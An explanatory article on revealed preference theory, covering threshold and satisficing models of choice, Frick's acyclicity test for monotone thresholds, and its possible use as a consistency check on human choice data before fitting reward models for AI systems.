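# Testing choices for consistency before inferring human values from them: threshold models of choice and the acyclicity test

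## What does it mean to infer values from choices, and what would a consistency test check?

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. Paul Samuelson, an American economist, founded it in 1938. He wanted consumer theory to rely on purchases instead of utility, which nobody could observe. Machine learning engineers now do something similar when they collect human choices and compute from them a score for an AI system to maximise. Both inferences depend on an assumption about how people choose. Some of these assumptions imply patterns that people's choices should follow, and a consistency test checks whether the recorded choices follow them.

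### Menus, acceptable options and utility

A menu is the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion. If a canteen offers soup and curry on Monday, and soup, curry and salad on Tuesday, those are two menus. Three dishes can form seven menus, counting those with only one dish, and n dishes can form 2ⁿ − 1.

People often find more than one option on a menu acceptable. Theorists therefore describe behaviour by a choice correspondence, a rule c that gives, for each menu A, the set c(A) of all options in A that the person finds acceptable. This set always has at least one member. Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, interprets it as the options that an observer might see the person take from A on different occasions. For example, if c({soup, curry}) = {soup, curry}, the person might have soup one day and curry another. Dean (2015) points out in his lecture notes, *Choice,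 Preferences and Utility*, that an observer sees only the option the person took, never the whole acceptable set. This objection is fair, but the theory is easiest to follow if we first assume that the observer knows the whole set.

In this literature, a utility function v represents a ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for soup, curry and salad represent the same ranking as scores of 100, 99 and −5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), earlier economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity and that social scientists should make do with comparisons.

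In the classical model of choice, a person brings the same v to every menu and finds acceptable exactly the options that score highest:

c(A) = {x in A : v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A}

Frick separates two postulates. The first is that the person's ranking of the options does not change with the menu. The second is that the ranking is complete, so the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

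### From choosing to preferring

Suppose the classical model holds and a person finds soup acceptable on a menu that also has curry. Then v(soup) is at least as high as v(curry), and economists say that soup is revealed preferred to curry. If the person also finds curry unacceptable on that menu, v(soup) is strictly higher and the preference is strict. A revealed preference relation is the full list of "this is better than that" statements that an observer derives from the choices by a stated rule.

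An inference from choices to values is only as good as the model of choice behind it. Dean gives the example of someone buying a bottle in a large wine shop. The buyer has not looked at everything there, so the bottle is almost certainly not their favourite in the shop, and an observer who concluded that they prefer it to all the others would be wrong. Dean advises treating revealed preference as an implication of a model of the chooser, not as true by definition.

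That advice goes against a behaviourist strain in economics, in which a preference is just a pattern of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a mentalist view, in which preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. The dispute probably doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict purchases. But Dean's caution seems plainly right if a machine is supposed to act on what people value, because people also choose things out of ignorance or by mistake.

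The weak axiom of revealed preference is a condition on choices alone. If x is acceptable on some menu that also contains y, then whenever y is acceptable on a menu containing both, x is too. For a finite set of options, and an observer who knows the choices from every menu, choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if they fit the classical model, meaning that some complete and transitive ranking explains them all. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, calls this equivalence foundational and cites Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for it. Checking the weak axiom on every menu therefore tests everything about the classical model that choices could show.

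Sensible people can make choices that violate these postulates. Schenone retells a case from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner, offered chicken or steak tartare, takes the chicken. Offered frog legs as well, the same diner takes the tartare. No fixed v fits both choices. But frog legs are a sign of a good restaurant, where the diner is willing to risk raw beef. The choices violate the postulate that the ranking stays the same when the menu changes, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that the diner is confused.

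### Why no ranking fits a cycle

Now let the canteen offer its dishes in pairs. From soup and curry the person accepts only soup. From curry and salad, only curry. From salad and soup, only salad. Each choice is unremarkable by itself. Together they require

v(soup) > v(curry) > v(salad) > v(soup),

so v(soup) would have to exceed itself, and no number does. Nor does the trouble come from using numbers. Any ranking of three dishes has to put something at the top, and whichever dish goes there, the person has turned it down for another. Acyclicity is the absence of any chain of revealed preferences, of whatever length, that leads from an option back to itself.

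Economists often add that a cycle can cost money. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, quote Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones who prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a small premium for each swap and ends up owning the property he began with. The story assumes that Jones keeps paying no matter how much he has already paid, which real people may not do. A bigger problem for inferring values is that if the observer drops any one of the three canteen choices, a ranking fits the other two, but whether soup, curry or salad comes top depends on which choice was dropped. The observer can't work out from the three choices alone which dish should be top.

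The weak axiom does not detect this cycle if the observer has only the three pairs. As Dean shows with the same pattern, each pair of dishes appears together only once, so no choice directly contradicts another. The violation appears when all three dishes are on one menu. The person must accept something, and if they accept soup, that conflicts with their earlier choice, because salad is also available and they accepted only salad when offered the two. The same argument works for the other two dishes. Bossert and Suzumura credit Arrow with extending the theory from budgets to all finite menus, and Sen with noticing that menus of two and three options are enough. With ten options, that still means 165 of the 1,023 possible menus, so an observer with an ordinary, incomplete record will have to look for cycles directly.

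Economists reached the same conclusion about shopping. Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's weak axiom from pairs to chains in 1950, and ten years later David Gale showed that choices among three or more goods can satisfy the weak axiom and still form longer cycles. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers routinely find violations of GARP (the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the no-cycle condition for purchases) in the field and in the laboratory, but do not routinely find strict reversals between just two bundles. A test that checked only for reversals between two bundles would miss most violations.

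Acyclicity is still less demanding than the weak axiom. In Schenone's example, a traveller accepts only Amsterdam when choosing between Amsterdam and Brussels, either option when Korea is paired with Brussels or with Amsterdam, and Amsterdam or Korea when all three are available. These choices contain no cycle, because the traveller never turns down Amsterdam or Korea. But they don't fit the classical model, in which Amsterdam and Brussels should tie with each other if both tie with Korea. The traveller may have no proper ranking, or may have one in which Korea is too close to each of the other two for the traveller to notice the difference. On the second reading, the choices are evidence of a ranking but show only part of it.

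### Choices as evidence for a machine

Value learning means inferring what people value from their behaviour or judgements so that an AI system can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. An older method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The engineer watches someone act, assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and looks for a reward function, a counterpart of v, under which it would be. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice from a menu of every course of action the person could have demonstrated. Likewise, when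 someone switches a robot off, the menu is to switch it off or leave it running. The chooser in this model is only approximately rational. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a coefficient β sets how steeply. As β grows without limit, the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as that of every other option on the menu, which is the revealed preference inequality from the canteen example with r written for v.

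The other method is the reward model, which engineers fit to human comparisons so that it scores each output as a stand-in for what people want. A labeller sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a recent tutorial, treats these marks as choices in the economist's sense. It assumes complete and transitive preferences and seeks a reward function that "rationalizes the data". Random noise in the perceived reward accounts for choices of the lower-reward answer. The noise usually takes a form due to Bradley and Terry, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a strictly stronger assumption than GARP. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that it is already a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference,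 and a stronger one when the labels come from many annotators who may disagree. Pooling labels can produce a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. If one labeller ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

Both methods need some assumption about the chooser. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model, and observe that most algorithms assume some simple form of noisy optimality, which is false of human beings. Even with a correct behavioural model, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. They cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that if a learner infers the behavioural model and the reward together from the data,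 and favours jointly simple explanations, there will always be degenerate solutions. The open question for Skalse and Abate is whether a slight error about how people choose leads to a slight or a large error about what they want.

### A gate before the inference

Searching for cycles tests part of the behavioural model. A person who has one ranking and never prefers a worse option to a better one cannot have cyclic strict preferences, no matter how poorly they tell options apart. Cycles can arise, however, from random mistakes or from a ranking that changes with the options available. Finding no cycle shows that some ranking is compatible with the choices, but not that the ranking reflects anything the person cares about. For example, a diner who always chose the dish that came first alphabetically would pass the test.

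Such a test could serve as a gate, a rule that allows inference from a body of choice data only if the data pass. An engineer would use a stated rule to list the revealed preferences, look for a chain that returns to its start, and fit no model if there was one. The standard reward-model fit, as Zeng and colleagues present it, chooses the reward function that makes the labels most probable. The formula is the same whether or not the labels contain a cycle, so a cycle would not stop the calculation.

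Some choices reveal the utility v only in part, as those of Schenone's traveller do. Frick gives a general treatment for people who accept a worse option alongside the best one as long as the gap in v does not exceed some threshold. Such choices do not in general determine v, but Frick shows that they still establish which option is better in some pairs. The rule used to infer these rankings matters a good deal, because a rule made for people who notice every difference in v will lead to conclusions that other people's choices do not support.

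An engineer could require choice data to pass an acyclicity test before a system infers anything from them. The argument for this is that if no single ranking could have produced the choices without error, a ranking fitted to them misdescribes some of them, and the engineer should at least know. One argument against it is that a single slip among thousands of comparisons can create a cycle and make the data fail. The test can also be very easy to pass. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that without further restrictions, any record of purchases can be explained by a constant utility function, which describes someone indifferent between everything.

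## How can choices depart from a person's ranking when options are hard to tell apart?

The traveller in the original example picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but accepts either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. Suppose v is 3 for Amsterdam, 2 for Korea and 1 for Brussels, and a gap of 1 is too small to notice. Then Amsterdam beats Brussels, Korea ties with both, and from all three the traveller accepts Amsterdam or Korea, as in the original example.

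Threshold models generalise this idea. Each has a benchmark utility v, which gives the ranking the person would act on if they could tell all the options apart, and a threshold δ. The person accepts every option on the menu whose v is within δ of the highest. The models differ in whether δ can change from menu to menu, and in which direction.

### One threshold for every menu

Economists have generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must also be indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected this assumption because it requires people to discriminate utility perfectly. In Luce's model the person accepts

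c(A) = {x in A : max v − v(x) ≤ δ}

where max v is the highest utility on the menu A and δ is the same number for every menu. Setting δ to zero gives back the classical model.

In the standard example, someone prefers a cup of coffee with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. The drinker is given 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

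Strict preferences, by contrast, cannot form a cycle in this model, because x beats y only if v(x) > v(y) + δ. Such a relation is called a semiorder. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) gives the usual axioms, which Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes published in 1958 as a simpler version of Luce's. First, nothing beats itself. Second, if x beats y and w beats z, then x beats z or w beats y. Third, if x beats y and y beats z, then any other option w must lose to x or beat z. The third axiom holds because v(x) is more than 2δ above v(z), so no option's value can be within δ of both. Any relation on a finite set that satisfies these axioms can be generated by some v and δ, so an observer can check for a fixed threshold without knowing v or δ.

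With a fixed threshold, adding an option to a menu can reveal which of two previously acceptable options is better. Frick illustrates this with a shopper who ignores price differences of less than 10 cents and is choosing among otherwise equally attractive candy bars. Offered bars at $0.99 and $0.95, the shopper accepts either, because they are only 4 cents apart. When a third bar at $0.87 is added, the 95-cent bar costs 8 cents more than the cheapest and stays acceptable, but the 99-cent bar costs 12 cents more and is no longer acceptable. An observer can now tell that the 95-cent bar is better than the 99-cent bar, even though the shopper's rule never distinguishes them directly.

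The threshold may exist because the shopper cannot tell the options apart, as with similar varieties of toothpaste, or because the shopper has decided that a few cents are not worth bothering about. Frick's formula covers both cases, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which applies.

Luce published another model of imperfect discrimination in 1959, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to its utility. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that engineers use to fit reward models. Horan calls the 1956 model a theory of limited discrimination and the 1959 model a theory of error-prone discrimination, and finds a weakness in each. The 1956 model, the semiorder, does not specify how often a person chooses each of the options they cannot tell apart. In the 1959 model, people occasionally choose an option no matter how bad it is. If soup, curry and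 salad have utilities 3, 2 and 1, a diner following this model chooses salad one time in six, and would still sometimes choose it if its utility were a thousandth of soup's.

Horan combines the two models. The person first eliminates any option they can clearly see is inferior, then chooses among the rest in proportion to utility. If the diner can tell soup from salad but can't tell curry from either, salad drops out, and the diner takes soup three times in five and curry twice in five. This seems a more believable account of ordinary choice than either model alone. It also treats never choosing an option quite differently from choosing it rarely, though the two are often hard to tell apart in a small sample of choices.

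### Thresholds that grow with the menu

A fixed threshold means that people discriminate equally well among two options and among two hundred. Frick drops this assumption. In the monotone threshold model the person accepts

c(A) = {x in A : max v − v(x) ≤ δ(A)}

where δ(A) ≤ δ(B) whenever every option in A is also in B. Adding options can make the person less discriminating but never more so. Frick calls this an overload effect, on top of limited discrimination. The condition compares a menu only with menus that contain it, so it places no direct restriction on how the threshold for two soups compares with the threshold for five desserts.

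Suppose our shopper ignores price gaps of up to 5 cents when there are two bars on the shelf, and up to 10 cents when there are three. Offered the 87-cent and 95-cent bars, the shopper takes only the cheaper one. Offered the 95-cent and 99-cent bars, the shopper will take either. With all three on the shelf, the shopper will take either the 87-cent or the 95-cent bar. The larger menu has made the 95-cent bar acceptable alongside the 87-cent bar, which beats it when only those two are offered. It has also ruled out the 99-cent bar, which was acceptable next to the 95-cent one. So adding an option can make the shopper stop distinguishing between one pair of bars and start distinguishing between another, even though the threshold has only gone up.

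Because the model keeps v fixed, the shopper's view of which bar is better never changes. Only the shopper's ability or willingness to act on that view changes, so an observer can hope to learn about v from the choices. Frick proved that a set of choices fits the model if and only if a particular revealed preference relation is acyclic.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, reached thresholds from another direction. He thought that people seldom optimise, because they lack the information and the computing capacity, and that they instead "satisfice": they choose something that meets their criteria without any guarantee that it is the best available. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, expresses this with a utility function u and a pass mark θ(A) for each menu:

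c(A) = {x in A : u(x) ≥ θ(A)}

The pass mark θ(A) can't exceed the highest utility on the menu, max u, because the person must accept something. This model is equivalent to a threshold model, since the equation δ(A) = max u − θ(A) converts any pass mark into a threshold and any threshold into a pass mark.

In the general satisficing model, which Fuad Aleskerov, Denis Bouyssou and Bernard Monjardet analysed in a 2007 book, the pass mark can vary from menu to menu without restriction, so the model permits some strange choices. In an example from Frick, adapted here to the canteen, a diner ranks soup above curry and curry above salad, accepts both dishes on every menu of two, and accepts only soup when all three are on offer. No monotone threshold, meaning one that cannot shrink as the menu grows, produces these choices. Because the diner accepts salad alongside soup, such a threshold would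 allow them to reject salad from the full menu only if curry were better than soup. In that case they would accept curry from the full menu, but they reject it.

Tyson's own model, expansive satisficing, restricts the pass mark. If a smaller menu is part of a larger one and contains at least one option that would pass on the larger menu, its pass mark must be at least as high as the larger menu's. Tyson derives this from the assumption that anyone who notices a preference between two options on a long menu will also notice it on a shorter menu that has both. He offers this as an answer to Jon Elster's challenge to satisficing theory, which was to explain why people have the aspiration levels they do.

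Tyson's worked example has four options, w, x, y and z, with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the person notices only that w is worse than the others, and accepts x, y and z. When w is removed, the person has fewer options to compare and becomes more demanding. They now notice that z is better than both x and y, and accept only z.

Within any one menu, Tyson's chooser sorts the options into levels. If the chooser notices that x beats z, they must also notice, for every other option y, that x beats y or that y beats z. With all three bars on the shelf, the candy-bar shopper notices that the 87-cent bar beats the 99-cent bar, but not that 87 cents beats 95 or that 95 beats 99. If Tyson's chooser also missed the difference between 87 and 95 cents, they would have to notice that 95 cents beats 99. They would then notice this even when only those two bars were on the shelf,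 where the actual shopper accepts either.

Tyson discusses Yossi Feinberg's proposed counterexample to the assumption that adding options never makes a choice easier. Choosing between a firing squad and the electric chair might well be harder than choosing among those two and dinner with the Queen at Buckingham Palace. Tyson replies that this does no harm to the assumption unless the person notices a preference between the two executions only when dinner is available. He concedes that Amartya Sen's case, "Tea or heroin?", clearly violates the assumption, because the menu itself carries information, as frog legs did for the diner choosing between chicken and steak tartare. *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (Tyson, 2007) states the assumption more generally, as perception that declines with the complexity of the choice, and treats adding options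 as a special case of increasing complexity. The more general version seems better, since ten nearly identical phone contracts are surely harder to choose among than ten contracts of which nine are obviously terrible.

### How the models fit together

Two conditions from Sen separate these models. Both compare a menu A with a larger menu B that contains all of it.

Condition α, or contraction, requires that if the person accepts an option from a set B, they still accept it when other options are removed, leaving a smaller set A.

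Condition β, or strong expansion, applies when a menu A is contained in a larger menu B. If the person accepts any option in A when choosing from B, they must also accept from B every option they accept from A. The options they accept from A are therefore either all accepted from B or all rejected.

Together, α and β are equivalent to the weak axiom, and so to the classical model. A fixed threshold always satisfies α, because the best option on a larger menu is at least as good as the best on a smaller one, so an option within δ of the larger menu's best is also within δ of the smaller menu's best. It can violate β, as the candy bars show. The shopper accepts both the 95-cent and 99-cent bars when they are the only two, but when the 87-cent bar is added, the shopper still accepts the 95-cent bar and no longer accepts the 99-cent bar. Expansive satisficing always satisfies β and can violate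 α. Frick proved that choices fit the fixed-threshold model if and only if they fit the monotone model and satisfy α, and that they fit expansive satisficing if and only if they fit the monotone model and satisfy β. Choices that fit both the fixed-threshold model and expansive satisficing are classical.

For each model, the table gives a set of choices that that model explains but no narrower model does. Every row except the classical one follows Frick's examples, with soup as the best dish and salad never better than curry. The last two columns show whether these particular choices satisfy α and β.

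| Model | Curry or salad | Soup or curry | Soup or salad | All three | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | curry | soup | soup | soup | yes | yes |
| Fixed threshold | both | both | soup | soup, curry | yes | no |
| Expansive satisficing | both | soup | soup | all three | no | yes |
| Monotone threshold | both | soup | soup | soup, curry | no | no |
| General satisficing | both | both | both | soup | yes | no |

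The fixed-threshold row uses utilities of 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of δ = 1. In the expansive-satisficing row, curry and salad have equal utility, and the diner insists on soup when there are two dishes but will eat anything when there are three. The monotone row uses utilities of 4, 2 and 1, with a threshold of 1 for two dishes and 2 for three. It follows the same pattern as the shopper whose threshold rises from 5 to 10 cents.

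The bottom row satisfies α but does not fit a fixed threshold because this diner's threshold shrinks as the menu grows. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Caliari and Petri (2025) show more generally that choices that fit the general satisficing model satisfy α exactly when some threshold that never grows with the menu can explain them. A threshold that never grows and never shrinks is fixed, so choices that satisfy α and also fit the monotone model fit Luce's model.

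An observer can therefore learn from how choices fail to be classical. A failure of β alone suggests that the person misses small differences between options. A failure of α suggests that something about the larger menu made the person choose worse, or that they learned something from it.

### Do larger menus really make people less discriminating?

In a 1982 experiment by Naresh Malhotra, people chose among hypothetical houses. Malhotra first asked them what level of each attribute they would like best, then checked how often they chose the house closest to that ideal. Frick reports that the average probability of choosing the closest house was 0.34 with 15 houses and 0.23 with 25. Picking at random would have given about 0.07 and 0.04, so people did far better than chance but still missed the closest house most of the time.

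These figures support limited discrimination much better than they support a growing threshold. Suppose people accept every house within some fixed distance of the best and then pick one of them at random. Someone who accepts three houses out of 15 will find the best one a third of the time. If ten more houses of the same sort are added, perhaps four or five will fall within that distance, and the success rate will drop to between 0.20 and 0.25 even though the threshold is the same. A growing threshold would lead to violations of α, where people accept a house from the long list that they reject from a shorter one, but these violations cannot be detected from average success rates. The measure of success is also questionable because it assumes that people want whichever house is closest to their stated ideal, and a buyer who cares much more about the garden than the garage may have good reasons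 to pick another.

In a 1976 experiment by John Payne, people facing six or more alternatives often reported either using shortcuts that resemble satisficing or eliminating options one attribute at a time. Susan Broniarczyk, reviewing consumer research in 2008, concluded that adding products to a menu makes people's choices more accurate at first and less accurate later. Frick argues that this favours the monotone model over Tyson's. If accuracy is measured by the worst acceptable option, then in Tyson's expansive satisficing a new option either makes the choice perfect or leaves the worst acceptable option at least as bad as before. The monotone model also allows choices to improve without becoming perfect. In its row of the table, adding soup to curry and salad improves the worst acceptable dish from salad to curry, but the diner still does not always take soup.

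The phrase "choice overload" often refers instead to shoppers being more likely to leave without buying when they face a large assortment, a finding Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made famous in 2000. Frick fits this into the monotone model by treating "walk away" as an option on every menu. A shopper who would buy any of the jams if it were the only one on offer may still walk away from a table of jams, because the threshold has risen enough to make leaving acceptable.

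Later work has weakened the general claim. A 2010 meta-analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average overload effect close to zero, though results varied a lot between experiments. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload depends on conditions such as how complex the options are and how unsure people are of what they want. So we can't assume that ten options always make people's choices less precise than five. An average effect near zero is still consistent with the monotone model, which allows the threshold to stay the same when options are added and rules out only a threshold that shrinks.

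Many researchers detect overload by looking for violations of regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Caliari and Petri point out that regularity can also fail when nobody is overloaded. For example, the shopper with a fixed 10-cent threshold, who picks at random among acceptable bars, chooses the $0.95 bar a third of the time when the others cost $0.98 and $0.99. Adding a bar at $0.87 makes the two most expensive bars unacceptable, so the $0.95 bar's share rises to a half. This violates regularity, yet the shopper now pays less on average. Caliari and Petri therefore count a violation as overload only if it can leave the chooser worse off. For people who first apply a threshold and then pick among the acceptable options, with better options more likely, they prove that overload in this sense occurs exactly when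 α fails. Limited attention, where people overlook good options entirely, is an alternative explanation for failures of α, but it produces different patterns of choice.

### Thresholds on separate attributes

All the models so far apply the threshold to overall utility, which rules out cycles when people choose between pairs. Cycles become possible if people instead apply thresholds to one attribute at a time.

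For example, a buyer might compare three products two at a time. Product a has quality 3 and price 3, b has quality 2 and price 2, and c has quality 1 and price 1. The buyer cares most about quality but ignores small differences in it, so they take the higher-quality product if the quality gap exceeds 1 and the cheaper product otherwise. The quality gap between a and b is 1, so the buyer takes b. The gap between b and c is also 1, so the buyer takes c. The gap between a and c is 2, so the buyer takes a. The buyer therefore strictly prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c.

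Such a rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, define it with a list of criteria f₁, f₂, …, in order of importance, and a threshold σ. To compare x with y, the person finds the first criterion on which they differ by more than σ and prefers the one that scores higher on it. Each criterion can have its own threshold, which in the example is 1 for quality and could be one half for price. Manzini and Mariotti defend the rule as more sensible than a strict order of priorities. Price might matter most to a house buyer, but hardly anyone would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

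In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people can behave this way in practice. He reported that earlier experiments had found no significant violations of transitivity once they allowed for random variation, and he designed options to bring them out. His five gambles ranged in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles had visibly different payoffs but odds that looked nearly the same. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff and between distant gambles by the odds.

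He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, picked the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weekly sessions. One subject took the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but took the first over the fifth only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. The violation was statistically significant for five of them. One subject explained that he chose by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart.

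In a second experiment, people chose between hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated each person's threshold for intellectual ability from a first session and used it to design new applicants. Among the 15 people he selected from 36, about 31% of triples were intransitive. Transitive preferences with random variation would have produced about 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder about 30%. However, the instructions may have contributed to this result, because they came close to suggesting the semiorder rule by telling people that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

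Tversky's experiments show that cycles can be stable and predictable. They do not show how common cycles are, because he selected his subjects and tailored the options, and he did not claim that they do. The cycles also depended heavily on the spacing of the options. Another 36 students each came for a single session and chose three times between the gambles in each pair. With the original gambles, 13 of them showed the circular pattern. Only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability, and eight when he shrank the differences in payoff.

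A sharp threshold is not even necessary. Tversky analysed a wider class of rules, in which the person takes the difference between x and y on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φ, and adds up the results. The person prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

where u₁, u₂ and so on measure how good an option is on each attribute. With three or more attributes, he proved, such preferences are always transitive only if every φ is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its weight. With two attributes, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of scale. Go back to products a, b and c, and suppose that a quality difference of d counts for d³/2 while a price difference counts for its own size. Between neighbours, quality counts for 0.5 and price for 1, so the cheaper product wins. Between a and c, quality counts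 for 4 and price for 2, so a wins. The cycle is the same as before, although this buyer ignores nothing and makes no mistakes in applying the rule.

When all the options are on one menu, someone with cyclic preferences has no best option, because each product loses to another. They still have to choose, and Manzini and Mariotti suggest that people do so by applying their criteria in turn, eliminating options at each step. When a, b and c are all available, the buyer first compares quality and eliminates c, which is 2 below a. The buyer then compares the prices of a and b and takes b. Offered only b and c, the same buyer takes c. An observer who saw only the choice from the full menu would conclude that the buyer ranks b first, while one who saw only the choice between b and c would conclude that the buyer ranks c above b.

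## What does the acyclicity test check, and how much of the ranking does it recover?

In the monotone threshold model, a person accepts an option x from a menu A when max v − v(x) ≤ δ(A), and the threshold δ(A) never shrinks when the menu gains options. An observer knows neither v nor δ, but some choices fit the model only if one particular option is better than another. Frick identifies two patterns of such choices, one within a single menu and one across two menus. The acyclicity test collects every "this is better than that" statement that either pattern supports and checks whether any of them form a cycle.

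### Two signs that one option is better

The simpler pattern is a rejection. Write x R y if there is some menu A from which the person accepts x and rejects y. Then x is within the threshold and y is not:

max v − v(x) ≤ δ(A) < max v − v(y)

so v(x) > v(y). All of this concerns one menu, so the argument holds however the threshold varies between menus. Economists already used R before Frick's paper.

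The relation Q seems to have been new. Write x Q y if y is on some menu A, and adding x to A makes the person reject an option they accepted before. Call the lost option w. Suppose x were no better than the best option already on A. Then the highest utility on the menu would be the same after x arrived, the threshold would be at least as large, and w would still be within it. But the person now rejects w. So x must be better than the best option on A, and therefore better than y. In symbols, with m(A) for the highest v on A, and A + x for the menu with x added,

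m(A) − v(w) ≤ δ(A) ≤ δ(A + x) < m(A + x) − v(w)

which gives m(A + x) > m(A). The middle inequality is the assumption that the threshold is monotone. Without it the argument collapses, because a person whose threshold fell when x arrived might reject w even if x were the worst thing on the menu.

The candy-bar shopper with a fixed 10-cent threshold shows both patterns. This shopper is willing to take the 99-cent bar when the only other option is the 95-cent bar, but rejects it once the 87-cent bar is added. By R, the 95-cent bar beats the 99-cent bar. By Q, the 87-cent bar beats the 95-cent bar, even though the shopper would take either of those two whenever both are on the shelf.

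Finally, x S y means that x R y or x Q y. Either implies v(x) > v(y), so a chain of these relations from x back to x would require v(x) to exceed itself. Choices from the monotone threshold model therefore never produce a cycle in S.

### From no cycles to a ranking

Frick proved the converse. If the set of options is finite and the observer knows what the person accepts from every menu, the choices fit the monotone threshold model if and only if S has no cycle. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet had studied the same model in their 2007 book but found only a condition that such choices must satisfy, not one that guarantees a fit.

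The proof takes any choices whose S is acyclic and builds a v and a δ that generate them, starting with the ranking. At least one option beats nothing in S, because otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one it beats and, with finitely many options, would eventually return to one already visited, which would be a cycle. An option that beats nothing goes at the bottom, and the same step is repeated with the remaining options. The resulting ranking agrees with every statement in S. Where S leaves two options unordered, either order is allowed.

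The next step is to assign the bottom option a utility of 1, the one above it 2, then 4, 8 and so on. Doubling ensures that the drop from an option to any lower one is larger than every drop that starts further down the ranking. For example, the smallest drop from an option worth 8 is 4, to the next option down, while the largest drop among the options below it is 3, from 4 to 1.

The thresholds come last, starting with the smallest menus. A menu with one option gets a threshold of 0. For larger menus there are two rules:

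- If the person accepts anything besides the top-ranked option, set δ(A) to the gap between the top-ranked option and the worst one they accept.
- If the person accepts only the top-ranked option, set δ(A) to the largest threshold already given to a smaller menu inside A.

These thresholds must admit exactly the options the person accepts and never shrink as menus grow. When the person accepts several options, R guarantees that each one ranks above every rejected option, so a cut-off at the worst accepted option separates the two groups.

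The harder case is a menu A from which the person accepts only the top option. A's threshold comes from a smaller menu B, and might be large enough to let in A's second-best option. If B lacks A's top option, doubling rules this out, because B's threshold is no larger than some gap between options in B, and every gap that starts at A's top option is larger than that. If B contains A's top option, we need only consider a B that lacks a single option z from A. If the person had accepted another option from B besides the top one, adding z would have made them reject that option, so z would beat the top option under Q. This can't happen, because the ranking agrees with Q. The person must therefore have accepted only the top option from B as well, and B's threshold came from smaller menus.

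Q also keeps the thresholds from shrinking. When a menu gains an option that isn't its new best, the person still accepts everything they accepted before, so the worst option they accept stays the same or gets worse, and the threshold stays the same or grows.

### A user who ticks acceptable replies

Frick gives a small example with four options, w, x, y and z. Suppose they are four replies to the same question, and an AI company shows a user different combinations of them, asking the user to tick every acceptable reply. The user ticks only w from {w, x}, only z from {y, z}, and w and z from {w, y, z}. From each of the other twelve combinations, the user ticks everything.

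R follows directly from the three menus with a rejection: w beats x, z beats y, and w beats y. Q comes from additions that make the user stop ticking a reply. Adding w to {x} again shows that w beats x, and adding z to {y} again shows that z beats y. Adding z to {w, y} gives new information, because the user ticks both replies before the addition but stops ticking y after it, so z must be better than both w and y.

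S puts z above w, and w above both x and y. By transitivity, z is also above x and y. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only x and y unranked relative to each other.

An engineer who showed this user only pairs would have learned that w is better than x and that z is better than y. Using R on every menu also shows that w is better than y. The user ticks both z and w whenever both are on the menu, so no rejection shows that z is better than w. Only Q shows that, and only Q shows that z is better than x.

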